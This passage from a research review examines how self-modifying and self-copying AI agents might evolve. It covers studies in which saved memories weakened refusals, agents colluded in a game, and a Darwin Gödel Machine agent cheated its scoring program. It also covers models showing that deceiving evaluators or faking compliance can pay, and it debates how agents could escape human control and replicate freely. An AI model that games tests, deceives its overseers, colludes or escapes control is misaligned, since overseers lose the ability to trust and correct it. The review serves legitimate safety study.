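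The researchers identified nine tool functions that had driven the improvement. The best agent from the method with sharing had eight of them. The best agent from the method without sharing had five, and the other four had appeared only in branches that did not lead to it. Sharing also helped with repairs. When the researchers broke an agent's code, a group that included a working agent fixed it in an average of 1.4 rounds, while an agent on its own took an average of five. The test had only five trials, but the slowest group repair took two rounds and the fastest solo repair took four.

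Harmful changes can spread by the same route. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools for themselves. Of the six models tested, the one that refused most often did so 7.28% of the time. Explicitly instructing it to check for safety raised its refusal rate to 69.0%. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and found that the effect of a similar warning varied widely. It reduced the share of malicious projects that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted from 86% to 3%, but Kimi-K2's acceptance rate fell only from 88% to 87%.

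The material that agents pass on can be plain text rather than a program. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, found that text can pass between unrelated agents through the instruction, memory and task files that they reread. Like a chain letter, such text can spread without helping the agents that carry it, as long as they tend to save and repeat it.

### Misevolution

Safety can also decline when nobody plants anything. Shao and colleagues call it misevolution when an agent changes itself in an unintended direction that leads to harm. They looked for it in weights, memory, tools and workflow (the part of the scaffold that sets the order of steps in a task).

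One of the largest effects came from memory. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although its weights had not changed. The comparison was with an agent that had no saved strategies, so a longer prompt may account for part of the drop in refusals.

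An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved well for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and came to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60 its safety score had fallen sharply. Liu and colleagues later gave 11 newer models histories in which similar shortcuts had earned good feedback. In the customer-service cases, the history raised GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in customer service, sales, medicine or finance, with or without the history.

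Tools that agents wrote for one task caused problems when they reused them for another. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that required a new tool, followed by a similar task with a hidden risk. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking archives and later use it on an archive built to cause damage. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average.

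In the workflow experiment, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after an automatic search had improved an agent's workflow for ordinary programming problems over 20 rounds. Refusals fell because the winning workflow wrote three solutions and combined them. When the request was harmful, the combining step favoured the most complete answer, so it might choose a working malicious program over a harmless mock-up.

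To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues examined models that had trained on problems the models wrote themselves. Safety declined in all of them, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual where the researchers tracked it over 200 training steps, unlike the sudden collapse in the customer-service test.

Simple remedies only partly helped. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A safety reminder in the workflow raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its original level.

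None of these agents reproduced, so the experiments do not show safety declining over generations. But a copy can inherit its parent's notes, tools and workflows. Unless someone reset these files, each new agent would start with any bad habits its parent had picked up.

### The Alignment Tipping Process

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studies two ways such a decline can reinforce itself. An agent may drift because breaking a rule has benefited it before, or because it has seen other agents benefit from breaking the rule.

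To test the first mechanism, they trained a small Qwen model to use a coding tool for mathematics where appropriate. Using the tool added overhead but helped with hard problems. The model then solved easy problems that didn't require the tool, and the scaffold recorded the results in the model's prompt. After five rounds, the model's use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. A version without the special training lost less accuracy, falling from 54.8% to 50.3%, and so finished more accurate than the trained model. Using the tool less often poses little danger in itself, but the experiment shows that a few rounds of experience can weaken trained behaviour.

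In the second experiment, eight agents played a game in which each chose whether to collude. If enough of them colluded, the colluders' money grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20%, and agents that stayed out kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done and how it had turned out.

When collusion needed four agents to succeed, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 35.7% of agents given the more effective of two kinds of training against it. But early successes encouraged others to collude, and the rate rose again. In one game among trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and the rate often fell to nearly zero.

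Whether the group began to collude thus depended on the payoffs as well as the agents. Training did last in another experiment, a bargaining game in which each agent had to keep pushing a value up or down according to its role. Over six rounds, trained agents rarely abandoned their roles, while untrained ones did so increasingly often. In all these experiments, the drift came from the record in the prompt, not from new weights. Deleting the record should therefore undo the drift, but a copy of an agent that inherits the record would also inherit the drift.

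### Two days on Moltbook

Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. OpenClaw keeps an agent's core instructions in a file called SOUL, which the agent can edit. The agents ran on four open-weight models, and their SOUL files started with a low, medium or high level of caution.

Agents on weaker models mostly read posts without changing anything, while those on stronger models edited the file. Agents on MiniMax-M2.1 made the most edits. Agents that started out highly cautious tended not to change their instructions.

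The researchers then took the SOUL file that a medium-caution MiniMax agent had rewritten and gave it to agents on all four models. They tested the agents before and after they received the file, using 30 web pages that contained hidden instructions, such as an instruction to reveal a secret key. The table gives the number of pages on which the attack worked, calculated from the reported percentages.

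| Model | Original file | Rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

Safety held steady or improved in every case. Three of the models also showed sideways inheritance, since they benefited from a file that an agent on a different model had written.

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the agents had read. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 were about safety awareness, a share so unusual that the researchers suspect heavy human influence. If the reading did cause the improvement, agents on a forum full of different advice might have changed for the worse. The evidence is also thin, because it covers only one rewritten file and one kind of attack, and a difference of one page in 30 could easily be chance. An agent that has become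 warier of strangers' instructions may be no more willing to follow its owner's. Still, the result counts against the idea that agents always become less safe when they rewrite themselves.

### Can an isolated population stay safe?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents cannot have all three of these properties at once: continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human input, and safety that never declines.

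#### The argument

Wang and colleagues treat safe behaviour as an ideal probability distribution, π\*, which gives each possible text the probability it would have under human standards of safety. The agents' actual outputs in round t follow another distribution, Pₜ. The gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(π\* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π\*(z) log [π\*(z) / Pₜ(z)]

The sum runs over all texts z. The gap is zero when the distributions match, and it grows when the agents rarely produce texts that are common under the ideal distribution.

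In each round the agents generate N samples, may filter them by their own criteria, and retrain only on what remains. Isolation means that the next state of the system depends on its current state alone, with no new information about π\*. The argument then has three steps:

1. The system cannot gain information about safe behaviour. This follows from a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, by which processing data cannot add information about its source.
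2. Rare behaviours go missing from the samples. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that it does not appear at all is (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a thousand and a thousand samples, this is about 37%.
3. When a safe behaviour and everything similar to it are missing, retraining does nothing to preserve it, and on average it becomes rarer still. Wang and colleagues assume this step.

Over many rounds, the agents would lose rare safe behaviours one after another, perhaps including the right response to an uncommon emergency.

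#### Where the proof falls short

The argument describes a real danger, but it does not prove that the three properties are incompatible. The first step shows only that information about safety cannot increase, so it could stay the same. The third step shows a decline, but it applies only once some safe behaviours have become very rare. Wang and colleagues conclude formally that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety, which is weaker than the impossibility they announce.

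Their measure also counts harmless changes as a loss of safety. Suppose the ideal gives two safe answers equal probability, and the agents come to give one 99% of the time and the other 1%. The divergence rises from 0 to about 1.6, although every answer is still safe.

Another gap in the proof concerns one of their proposed remedies, which is to compare the agents with the original model at regular intervals and roll back changes that have gone too far. An isolated system could do this without outside help if it stored a copy of the original model. It would then lose safety only if it failed to use information it still had. Such checks might slow the agents' evolution, but the proof doesn't rule them out.

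#### The tests

Wang and colleagues also ran two small systems built on the model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. Both systems became easier to trick into giving harmful answers and less accurate on a test of truthfulness. In the first system, the average harmfulness of answers to prompts designed to trick it rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

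The results agree with Shao and colleagues' findings but only weakly support the theorem, which concerns agents that retrain by imitating their own samples. The first system learned from rewards instead, and the second changed its memory. Also, 20 rounds with one small model cannot establish that a decline is inevitable.

Wang and colleagues' third piece of evidence is a set of conversations from Moltbook, in which agents joined an invented religion and went along with a plan to destroy civilisation. They call Moltbook a closed system, but Liu and colleagues' findings suggest that people strongly influenced what appeared there. The theorem therefore does not apply to Moltbook, and the safety gains that Liu and colleagues measured do not contradict the theorem.

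A decentralised population on the open internet would also constantly take in human text, software and feedback, so it would not be isolated. That contact would protect safety only if it rewarded safe behaviour. Outside feedback can also reward bad behaviour, as it did when the customer gave a high rating for an unreasonable refund.

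## How selection changes a population of agents

A habit that one agent picks up and passes on affects a population only if it becomes common. That depends on how many successors its carriers leave and how often those successors keep the habit. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates these two effects. It applies to agents as well as animals, but it only describes the change from one generation to the next. To predict change over many generations, researchers have to make assumptions about how agents produce successors. Two models from 2026 do this for agents that design or improve their successors.

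### The Price equation

Suppose that each agent has a trait that can be written as a number, z. It might be the share of harmful requests that the agent refuses, or simply 1 if its notes contain a certain line and 0 if they don't. Let w be the number of successors the agent leaves, and w̄ the average of w over the population. From one generation to the next,

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

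The first term represents selection. The covariance Cov(w, z) is the average of w × z minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more successors.

The second term covers changes between parent and successor, such as copying errors, deliberate edits and lessons learned. Δz is the average trait of an agent's successors minus the agent's own, and E means the average over all parents. Because Δz is multiplied by w, an agent that ruins its own instructions and then leaves no successors adds nothing to this term. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) notes that the two terms often oppose each other, with selection improving a trait while imperfect inheritance degrades it.

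### From 1% to half the population

In this example, a variant makes up 1% of a population, and each agent carrying it leaves 10% more copies per generation than each of the other agents. The trait z is 1 for the variant and 0 for the rest, and w is 1.1 for the variant and 1 for the rest. If copying is exact, the second term is zero, and the change in the variant's share is the covariance, 0.00099, divided by w̄, 1.001. The share therefore rises by about a tenth of a percentage point in the first generation.

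However, the gain compounds. The ratio of variant to other agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the two groups are equal after t generations, where 1.1ᵗ = 99 and t = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48. The variant makes up only 9% of the population after 24 generations, but 99% after 96.

Selection can greatly change how a population behaves even if no agent changes its own behaviour. Cadotte works through a case in which 10% of agents produce an unauthorised copy at 51% of their opportunities, compared with 1% for the others. The average is 6%, below a limit of 11%. If the riskier agents leave twice as many successors, the average passes the limit in the second generation, when it reaches 16%. Tests of the riskier variant at the start and the end would give the same results.

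How long 48 generations would take depends on what counts as a generation. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. At that pace the variant would need 12 to 48 years. In Palisade's chain of four machines, each new copy took a little under an hour, so 48 generations would take less than two days. A population on TV boxes, at three to six days per copy, would need five to ten months. A 10% advantage might easily last two days, but over decades people would probably replace the agents and their environment many times.

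Imperfect inheritance can stop the variant from spreading. If 5% of its successors lose the relevant line, perhaps because the scaffold trims long notes, the second term cancels more than half of the first generation's gain. If more than about 9% lose it, the variant declines even though it leaves the most successors.

Chance also matters while a variant is rare. The 48-generation figure leaves it out, which is reasonable for a hundred carriers among ten thousand agents but not for a single carrier among a hundred. In a standard model that Cadotte also uses, each generation's parents are drawn at random, with fitter agents more likely to be drawn. In that model, a variant with a 10% advantage that starts with a single carrier dies out more than four times in five.

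#### Who is the parent?

The Price equation is true by arithmetic, so it holds for real agents as long as their successors can be counted and traced to the agents they came from. The equation's usual form requires each descendant to have exactly one ancestor, but in cases such as learning, it is unclear what the ancestors and descendants are. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) relaxes the requirement for such cases. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) mentions an earlier extension that allows for immigration and the mixing of genes.

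Agents that borrow from each other raise the same difficulty. In Weng and colleagues' system, an agent wrote its next version using code changes from another line of descent. An observer could count only the agent that wrote the new version as its parent and put everything borrowed into the second term. The sum would still be right, but the spread of a tool through a shared library would then count as change between parent and successor, even if the tool spread because its traits made it more likely to be copied. To detect that selection, the observer would have to count copies of the tool instead of copies of the agents.

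### When agents design their successors

If the trait z is fitness itself, the selection term becomes the variance of w divided by w̄, which is never negative. So if copying is exact and each variant's fitness stays the same, average fitness cannot fall, a result that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1930. Average fitness can fall when copying is inexact. A design that leaves ten copies, nine of them broken, is soon outnumbered by one that leaves three working copies.

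*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from these results and examines what changes when an AI writes its successor. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, but a designed successor may have little in common with its parent. There are also so many possible programs that a lineage will practically never return to an earlier one. The number of programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Harris therefore replaces the fixed list of variants used in biological models with an endless tree, in which each program branches to the programs it might design.

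People set a program's fitness, which in this model is the computing power they give to its descendants. The programs determine variation, which is the probability that one program designs another. People can refuse to run a design, but they cannot choose which designs a program proposes.

#### Average fitness need not rise

Harris gives a counterexample in which every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is a little worse than its parent. With no alternatives to select from, fitness can fall to zero. Real systems usually produce several candidates, but they still can't select a good design that no program has proposed.

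A program's long-run success also depends on the successors it designs, not just its own fitness. Harris measures this success by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation over the very long run. A mediocre program can beat an excellent one if it designs much better successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the same idea when it scores a parent by its descendants.

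Harris proves that average fitness climbs to the highest reachable level under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy is as fit as the original and makes only exact copies of itself. These copies preserve the best design so far while other programs try new ones. A weaker condition is that every program has a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees only that long-run growth reaches η times the best possible level, or a tenth of it if η is 10%.

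Software easily meets part of the locking condition, because a computer can copy a file exactly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive similarly keeps old agents available as parents. But a locked copy must also stay as fit as it was, and an unchanged agent that spreads through one security flaw becomes less fit as owners fix that flaw.

The division of control fits a company that decides which agents to run, but not agents on stolen machines, where nobody allocates the computing power. Harris's equations would still apply if the environment set fitness, but people could no longer improve the outcome by choosing what to reward. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs and merging of code, both of which already happen, as well as programs that adjust their designs to what others are doing.

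### If deceiving the evaluator pays

People may decide which programs to copy by talking to them or reading their work, so a program can get copied more by seeming better than it is. Harris models fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deception. Under the locking conditions, both parts rise to their highest reachable values, because total fitness is highest only when both parts are.

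Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability can contribute up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 2. An honest lineage with the full 10 units from capability does well at first. But an equally capable, fully deceptive lineage has 12 units, so it multiplies 1.2 times as fast each generation. After 25 generations, its size relative to the honest lineage has grown about 95-fold, even though the evaluators have rewarded competence throughout.

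The proof assumes that capability and deception evolve independently. If deceiving people took effort away from useful work, the fittest program might have less of both. If more capable programs were also better deceivers, both traits would increase even faster. Harris suggests making reproduction depend on automated tests of performance, so that programs would gain nothing by fooling human judges. Harris acknowledges that programs could still gain by cheating on the tests, and a Darwin Gödel Machine agent has already cheated in this way.

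Punishing bad behaviour can have a similar effect. In their paper on coevolution, Lo and Zhao compare four inherited types of AI. The first serves only itself. The second complies with what people want, and loses 10% of its successors by doing so. The third serves itself but gives up 15% of its successors to look compliant, and the fourth gives up 20% to copy itself where people cannot penalise it. People take away some of the successors of any AI they judge to be self-serving, but they misjudge the first two types 10% of the time.

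| Share of successors taken away | Self-serving | Compliant | Looks compliant | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

The figures show each type's growth as a fraction of what a self-serving AI would achieve without penalties. Genuinely compliant AIs grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't deter the self-serving type, while a stronger one hurts compliant AIs so badly when people misjudge them that faking compliance becomes the better strategy.

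With the resources the model assumes for complying and faking, there would be no upper limit on the penalty if people misjudged fewer than about one AI in 18. Compliance could never prevail, however, if faking it took fewer resources than the real thing. The model's values are illustrative, and the comparison probably varies by task for actual agents, since a passed test may be easier to fake than a working program.

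### Three kinds of evolution

Harris's programs can get worse at designing successors. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao instead assume that learning and search move agents toward a target, and compare how quickly a population reaches it under Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution.

#### The measure

In each generation of the model, agents choose between two actions, and only those that choose the successful one leave successors. The first action succeeds with probability p. A lineage whose members all chose the likelier action would die out the first time that action failed. The fastest-growing lineage therefore splits its members between the two actions, with a fraction p choosing the first.

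A population in which a fraction f chooses the first action loses some growth compared with this ideal. Lo and Zhao call the loss growth regret:

R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now measuring how far the population's behaviour is from the best behaviour for its environment. It is zero when f = p.

#### The ordering

Lo and Zhao then change the environment so that p jumps from 0.4 to 0.6. One agent in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest keep the old behaviour. Under Darwinian evolution, the rare lineage has to outgrow the others. Under Lamarckian evolution, the old lineage also learns, closing 10% of its remaining gap to the new best behaviour in each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, the old lineage first generates one or more variants, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half.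 An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

The table gives the average number of generations until regret falls to a given share of its starting value, over 200,000 simulated histories.

| Regret left | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
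| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay comes from waiting for a very rare lineage to become common. Going from 10% to 0.1% takes 35 generations under Darwinian evolution and 22 under Lamarckian evolution, a much smaller difference. If no agent had the right behaviour at the start, the Darwinian population would never adapt, because the model doesn't include mutation.

#### How effective learning has to be

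Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run only if learning shrinks the gap faster than selection alone would shrink the old lineage relative to the new one. The condition is λ > 1 − e^(−Δ), where λ is the share of the gap that learning closes per generation and Δ is the old behaviour's growth regret in the new environment. Here Δ is 0.081, so λ must exceed about 7.8%.

Weak learning can make a population adapt more slowly than no learning at all. With λ at 1%, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to cut regret to 1%, while the Darwinian one takes 145. Learning improves the old lineage just enough to compete with the better one, which then takes longer to replace it. Adding search always speeds up Lamarckian evolution in the long run, though each extra variant helps less than the one before.

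Real agents can inherit files, save lessons and test new versions of themselves, so they have the three abilities that distinguish the mechanisms. The model also requires that learning reliably improves them, which is less clear. Han and colleagues' mathematics agents and the customer-service agent got worse with experience. The 10% figure for λ is an illustration, not an estimate from real agents.

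Generations may also differ in length, because copying a file and starting it is quick, while testing ten variants properly could take days. But in this example, agent-directed evolution with one variant could have generations about 23 times as long as Darwinian ones before it lost its lead.

#### Fast progress toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Search and learning move the agents to that target as quickly as to the right one, and having more variants speeds this up. Their scores keep improving, but their true growth regret never reaches zero.

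Selection can still correct the population if some agents have kept the right behaviour, because the number of successors an agent leaves depends on what works, not on the evaluator's opinion. But selection corrects small errors slowly. If the target were 0.55 instead of 0.6, the better lineage's growth advantage would be about a sixteenth of what it was against the old behaviour. That lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one agent in 10,000 to half the population.

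In this model, the "right" behaviour is whatever leaves the most successors. That may be close to what people want if a company copies only the agents its customers find useful. But the same selection would favour agents that are better at breaking into machines if that is how they spread.

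## Whether AI evolution will stay under human control

Selection makes agents better at whatever gets them copied, so how they evolve depends heavily on who or what decides which agents get copied. People now make nearly all of these decisions. Since 2023, AI researchers, biologists and philosophers have argued in print about how long this human control will last and whether it is enough to keep AI safe.

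### Competition as natural selection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks opened the dispute in 2023 by arguing that evolution could turn AI against human interests even if only people copied AI systems. He reasoned that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that competition among companies and countries is a form of natural selection, so the most successful AI systems will tend to be selfish. An AI is selfish in this sense if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whatever its motives.

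In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich describe how Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to the AI market. AI systems differ, new versions resemble earlier ones, and companies keep and copy some more than others. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can also use illegal methods, so it will usually earn more, and other firms will imitate it. An agent that is hard to switch off will also tend to stay in use longer. Firms that check every decision their agents make fall behind firms that let their agents decide.

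Hendrycks considered several ways cooperation might evolve instead and found most unpromising. People help others who can return the favour, but an AI far more capable than any human would gain little from human favours. Animals help their relatives, but an AI's closest relatives would be other AIs.

If this is right, a breeder setting offers little protection, because breeders would choose the selfish agents to avoid losing to competitors who did.

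### The domestication objection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI products can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody with foresight chooses.

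Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, using a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, copying is faithful but not perfect, changes are mostly small, offspring inherit from only a few parents, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. AI development departs from this pattern because designers make large, deliberate changes and companies borrow from one another, which mixes lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich consider the most important difference to be that intelligent people guide the selection.

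But a less Darwinian process isn't always safer. Bacteria also borrow genes from other lineages, and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks points out in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* that this is how many of them acquire resistance to antibiotics. Guided selection is the stronger part of the objection, because it affects which traits succeed.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. An agent whose owner pays for its servers but lets it decide when to copy itself would be partly domesticated in much the same way.

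Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Domestication makes animals tame only when breeders want them tame. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI systems to kill. The objection therefore still leaves many reasons to worry. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of the joint paper, Boudry describes Friederich as much more worried about AI than Boudry is.

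#### Does competition make products less safe?

Hendrycks could answer that AI companies care more about profits than about making AI tame. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce standards. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety.

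Boudry and Friederich agree that AI is harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI could cause harm in ways that nobody has listed. Engineers also understand aircraft far better than they understand the inside of a large AI model. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason why these differences would favour selfishness in particular.

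One reason may be that the aviation example depends on visible harm. Foresight protects people only against traits they can detect and have a reason to remove. A crash is public and costs the airline money, but if an agent makes money by deceiving a supplier who never finds out, its owner has no reason to replace it. Deception spreads this way in Harris's model, even though people set the criteria for success.

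### How breeders could lose control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS in April 2026. Their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They treat it as a separate class of risk because it could become dangerous without being more intelligent than people. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. An AI population that copies itself efficiently would also sooner or later take resources that people need, whatever its original purpose.

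The three researchers agree with Boudry and Friederich that breeding and blind selection are very different, but they are concerned that breeding may turn into blind selection.

#### Selecting for intelligence

Farmers have mostly bred animals for traits, such as milk yield, that do not affect how easily farmers can control them. AI companies select for cognitive ability, the main advantage people have over the animals they breed. Müller and his co-authors therefore expect human control of AI to weaken as this selection succeeds.

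Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for decades, and that the programs are no harder to control even though they now play far better than any grandmaster. A drive to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

An AI agent with a command line and an internet connection can act on the systems that are supposed to contain it, so selecting it for success at its tasks may also select for getting around obstacles, including some safety measures. Chess programs show that skill can grow without any drive to escape, but they can only choose moves.

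#### Many breeders with different aims

A company may select for obedience, but others can then select the same model for other traits. A social media platform might favour agents that keep people scrolling, and criminals might favour agents that evade filters. Boudry still counts this as breeding and blames any harm on human intentions, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes addictive. Having many breeders with different aims also makes it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction.

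A criminal who breeds agents to break into computers and avoid detection is giving them the abilities they would need to survive without a breeder. If those agents escaped into the ecosystem setting, where no one controls their breeding, people would already have adapted them to it.

#### Imperfect control

Attempts to control AI agents can favour those that escape control, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders try to remove a million agents, of which 1,000 are good at hiding. Each sweep removes 99% of ordinary agents but only half of the hiders. After two sweeps, about 350 agents remain, and 250 of them are hiders. If the survivors then multiply back to a million in the same proportions, the next sweep will remove only about 64% of them, compared with 99% for the first.

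Boudry accepts this argument. The example also shows why speed matters, since two quick sweeps removed more than 99.9% of the population and a few more could have eliminated it before it recovered.

### What tests can miss

Boudry condensed the objections into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but said its nearness had been overstated. Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026 that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", meaning their outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour easily miss rare failures. If an agent fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks will miss the failure about nine times in ten. Once customers give copies of the agent a million tasks a day, there will be about ten such failures a day.

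Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders have nearly always worked this way. For thousands of years they bred dogs without knowing anything about genes. But Boudry and Friederich's paper mentions that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties when a dormant gene became active again. Breeders can tolerate such accidents because a bad potato harms only those who eat it, and breeders can stop planting the variety. A hidden fault in an AI model may be present in millions of copies before anyone notices, and if the fault leads agents to copy themselves, withdrawing the original won't remove the copies.

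#### Does deception need a motive?

The two sides also disagree about what counts as deception. Boudry argues that in biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, as when a moth's wing markings fool a predator, whereas a deployed language model gains no such benefit. It has learned from human writing, so it continues a story about a treacherous AI the way such stories usually go. Developers who notice deceptive behaviour also retrain the model, so deception should reduce the model's fitness.

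Boudry and Friederich add that an AI must already be selfish to hide its selfishness from human selectors, so the hiding cannot explain how it became selfish. A Darwinian explanation would require deception to build up over many generations without the designers successfully selecting against it.

Müller and colleagues reply that the origin of deception doesn't matter much, because deception from either evolution or training gives an AI leverage over people, who might then help it to copy itself or fail to stop it. In their own letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh consider deception more serious when deceptive variants can persist, recombine and undergo selection across many deployments.

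The Darwin Gödel Machine is a small example of how deception could affect reproduction. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, so the agent that cheated its way to a perfect score improved its chances of reproducing, whether or not it aimed to. Such cheating would spread as long as the scoring program failed to detect it, which partly answers the charge of circularity. But Boudry is right that one successful cheat is far from a lineage that becomes more deceptive over many generations.

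#### Does self-replication bring the danger closer?

Müller and colleagues cite the replication experiments at Fudan and Palisade as evidence that the danger is near. They write that AI systems have replicated "without explicit prompting", which is true of some of the Fudan cases but not the main tests. They acknowledge that the ability to replicate did not evolve, but argue that it makes an ecosystem possible.

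*What Does AI Want?* does not address those experiments. The experiments weaken Boudry and Friederich's earlier claim that people fully control AI reproduction, since a copy could now start without anyone's approval. But researchers started the chains of copies and could stop them. Commenters on Boudry's essay also raised an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A break-out shows that agents can get past a barrier, but they would be feral only if they kept reproducing outside it.

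### If agents went feral

Boudry thinks self-copying AI will probably get loose at some point, by accident or because someone releases it. Boudry also expects it to be hard to eradicate, noting that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated. The disagreement is about what would happen next.

AI agents' domesticated origins might limit the damage they do if they escape human control. A reader of Boudry's first essay observes that feral dogs remain friendlier than wolves, because their ancestors' breeding still shapes them. Domestication can also make animals less able to survive in the wild, according to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how animals and plants become feral, although many domesticated species have survived there. Agents may lose their tameness faster than dogs do. Further training can remove an open-weight model's refusals, and in Shao and colleagues'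 experiment, saved notes alone greatly weakened refusals.

Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and security software, in which obedient AI helps to find and stop feral AI. Arms races in nature rarely end with parasites wiping out their hosts or predators wiping out their prey. An AI could win permanently only if it improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond, which Boudry considers very implausible.

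These comparisons make human extinction seem less likely, but they do not rule out a catastrophe. Smallpox killed vast numbers of people without threatening humanity's survival. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, but AI agents depend on people only as long as people maintain the agents' computers and power supplies.

Boudry and Friederich also suggest that an advanced AI that escaped human control might plan its own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. People would still have lost control, and unless all the lineages agreed on a plan, those that multiplied fastest could displace the others.

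### A new kind of individual

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think evolvable AI could cause a major evolutionary transition, a term that Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced in the 1990s. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) describes such transitions as creating a hierarchy in which each new level is a new population of things that reproduce and evolve. For example, separate genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells formed multicellular organisms. The theory also covers changes in how information is stored and passed on, such as the origin of human language.

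Evolvable AI would give evolution a new material and new units to act on, which Müller and his co-authors call a possible "Life 2.0". Szathmáry warned that AI might then replace or dominate humans. The theory does not predict this, though. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought that the past transitions might easily not have occurred and that there might be no more.

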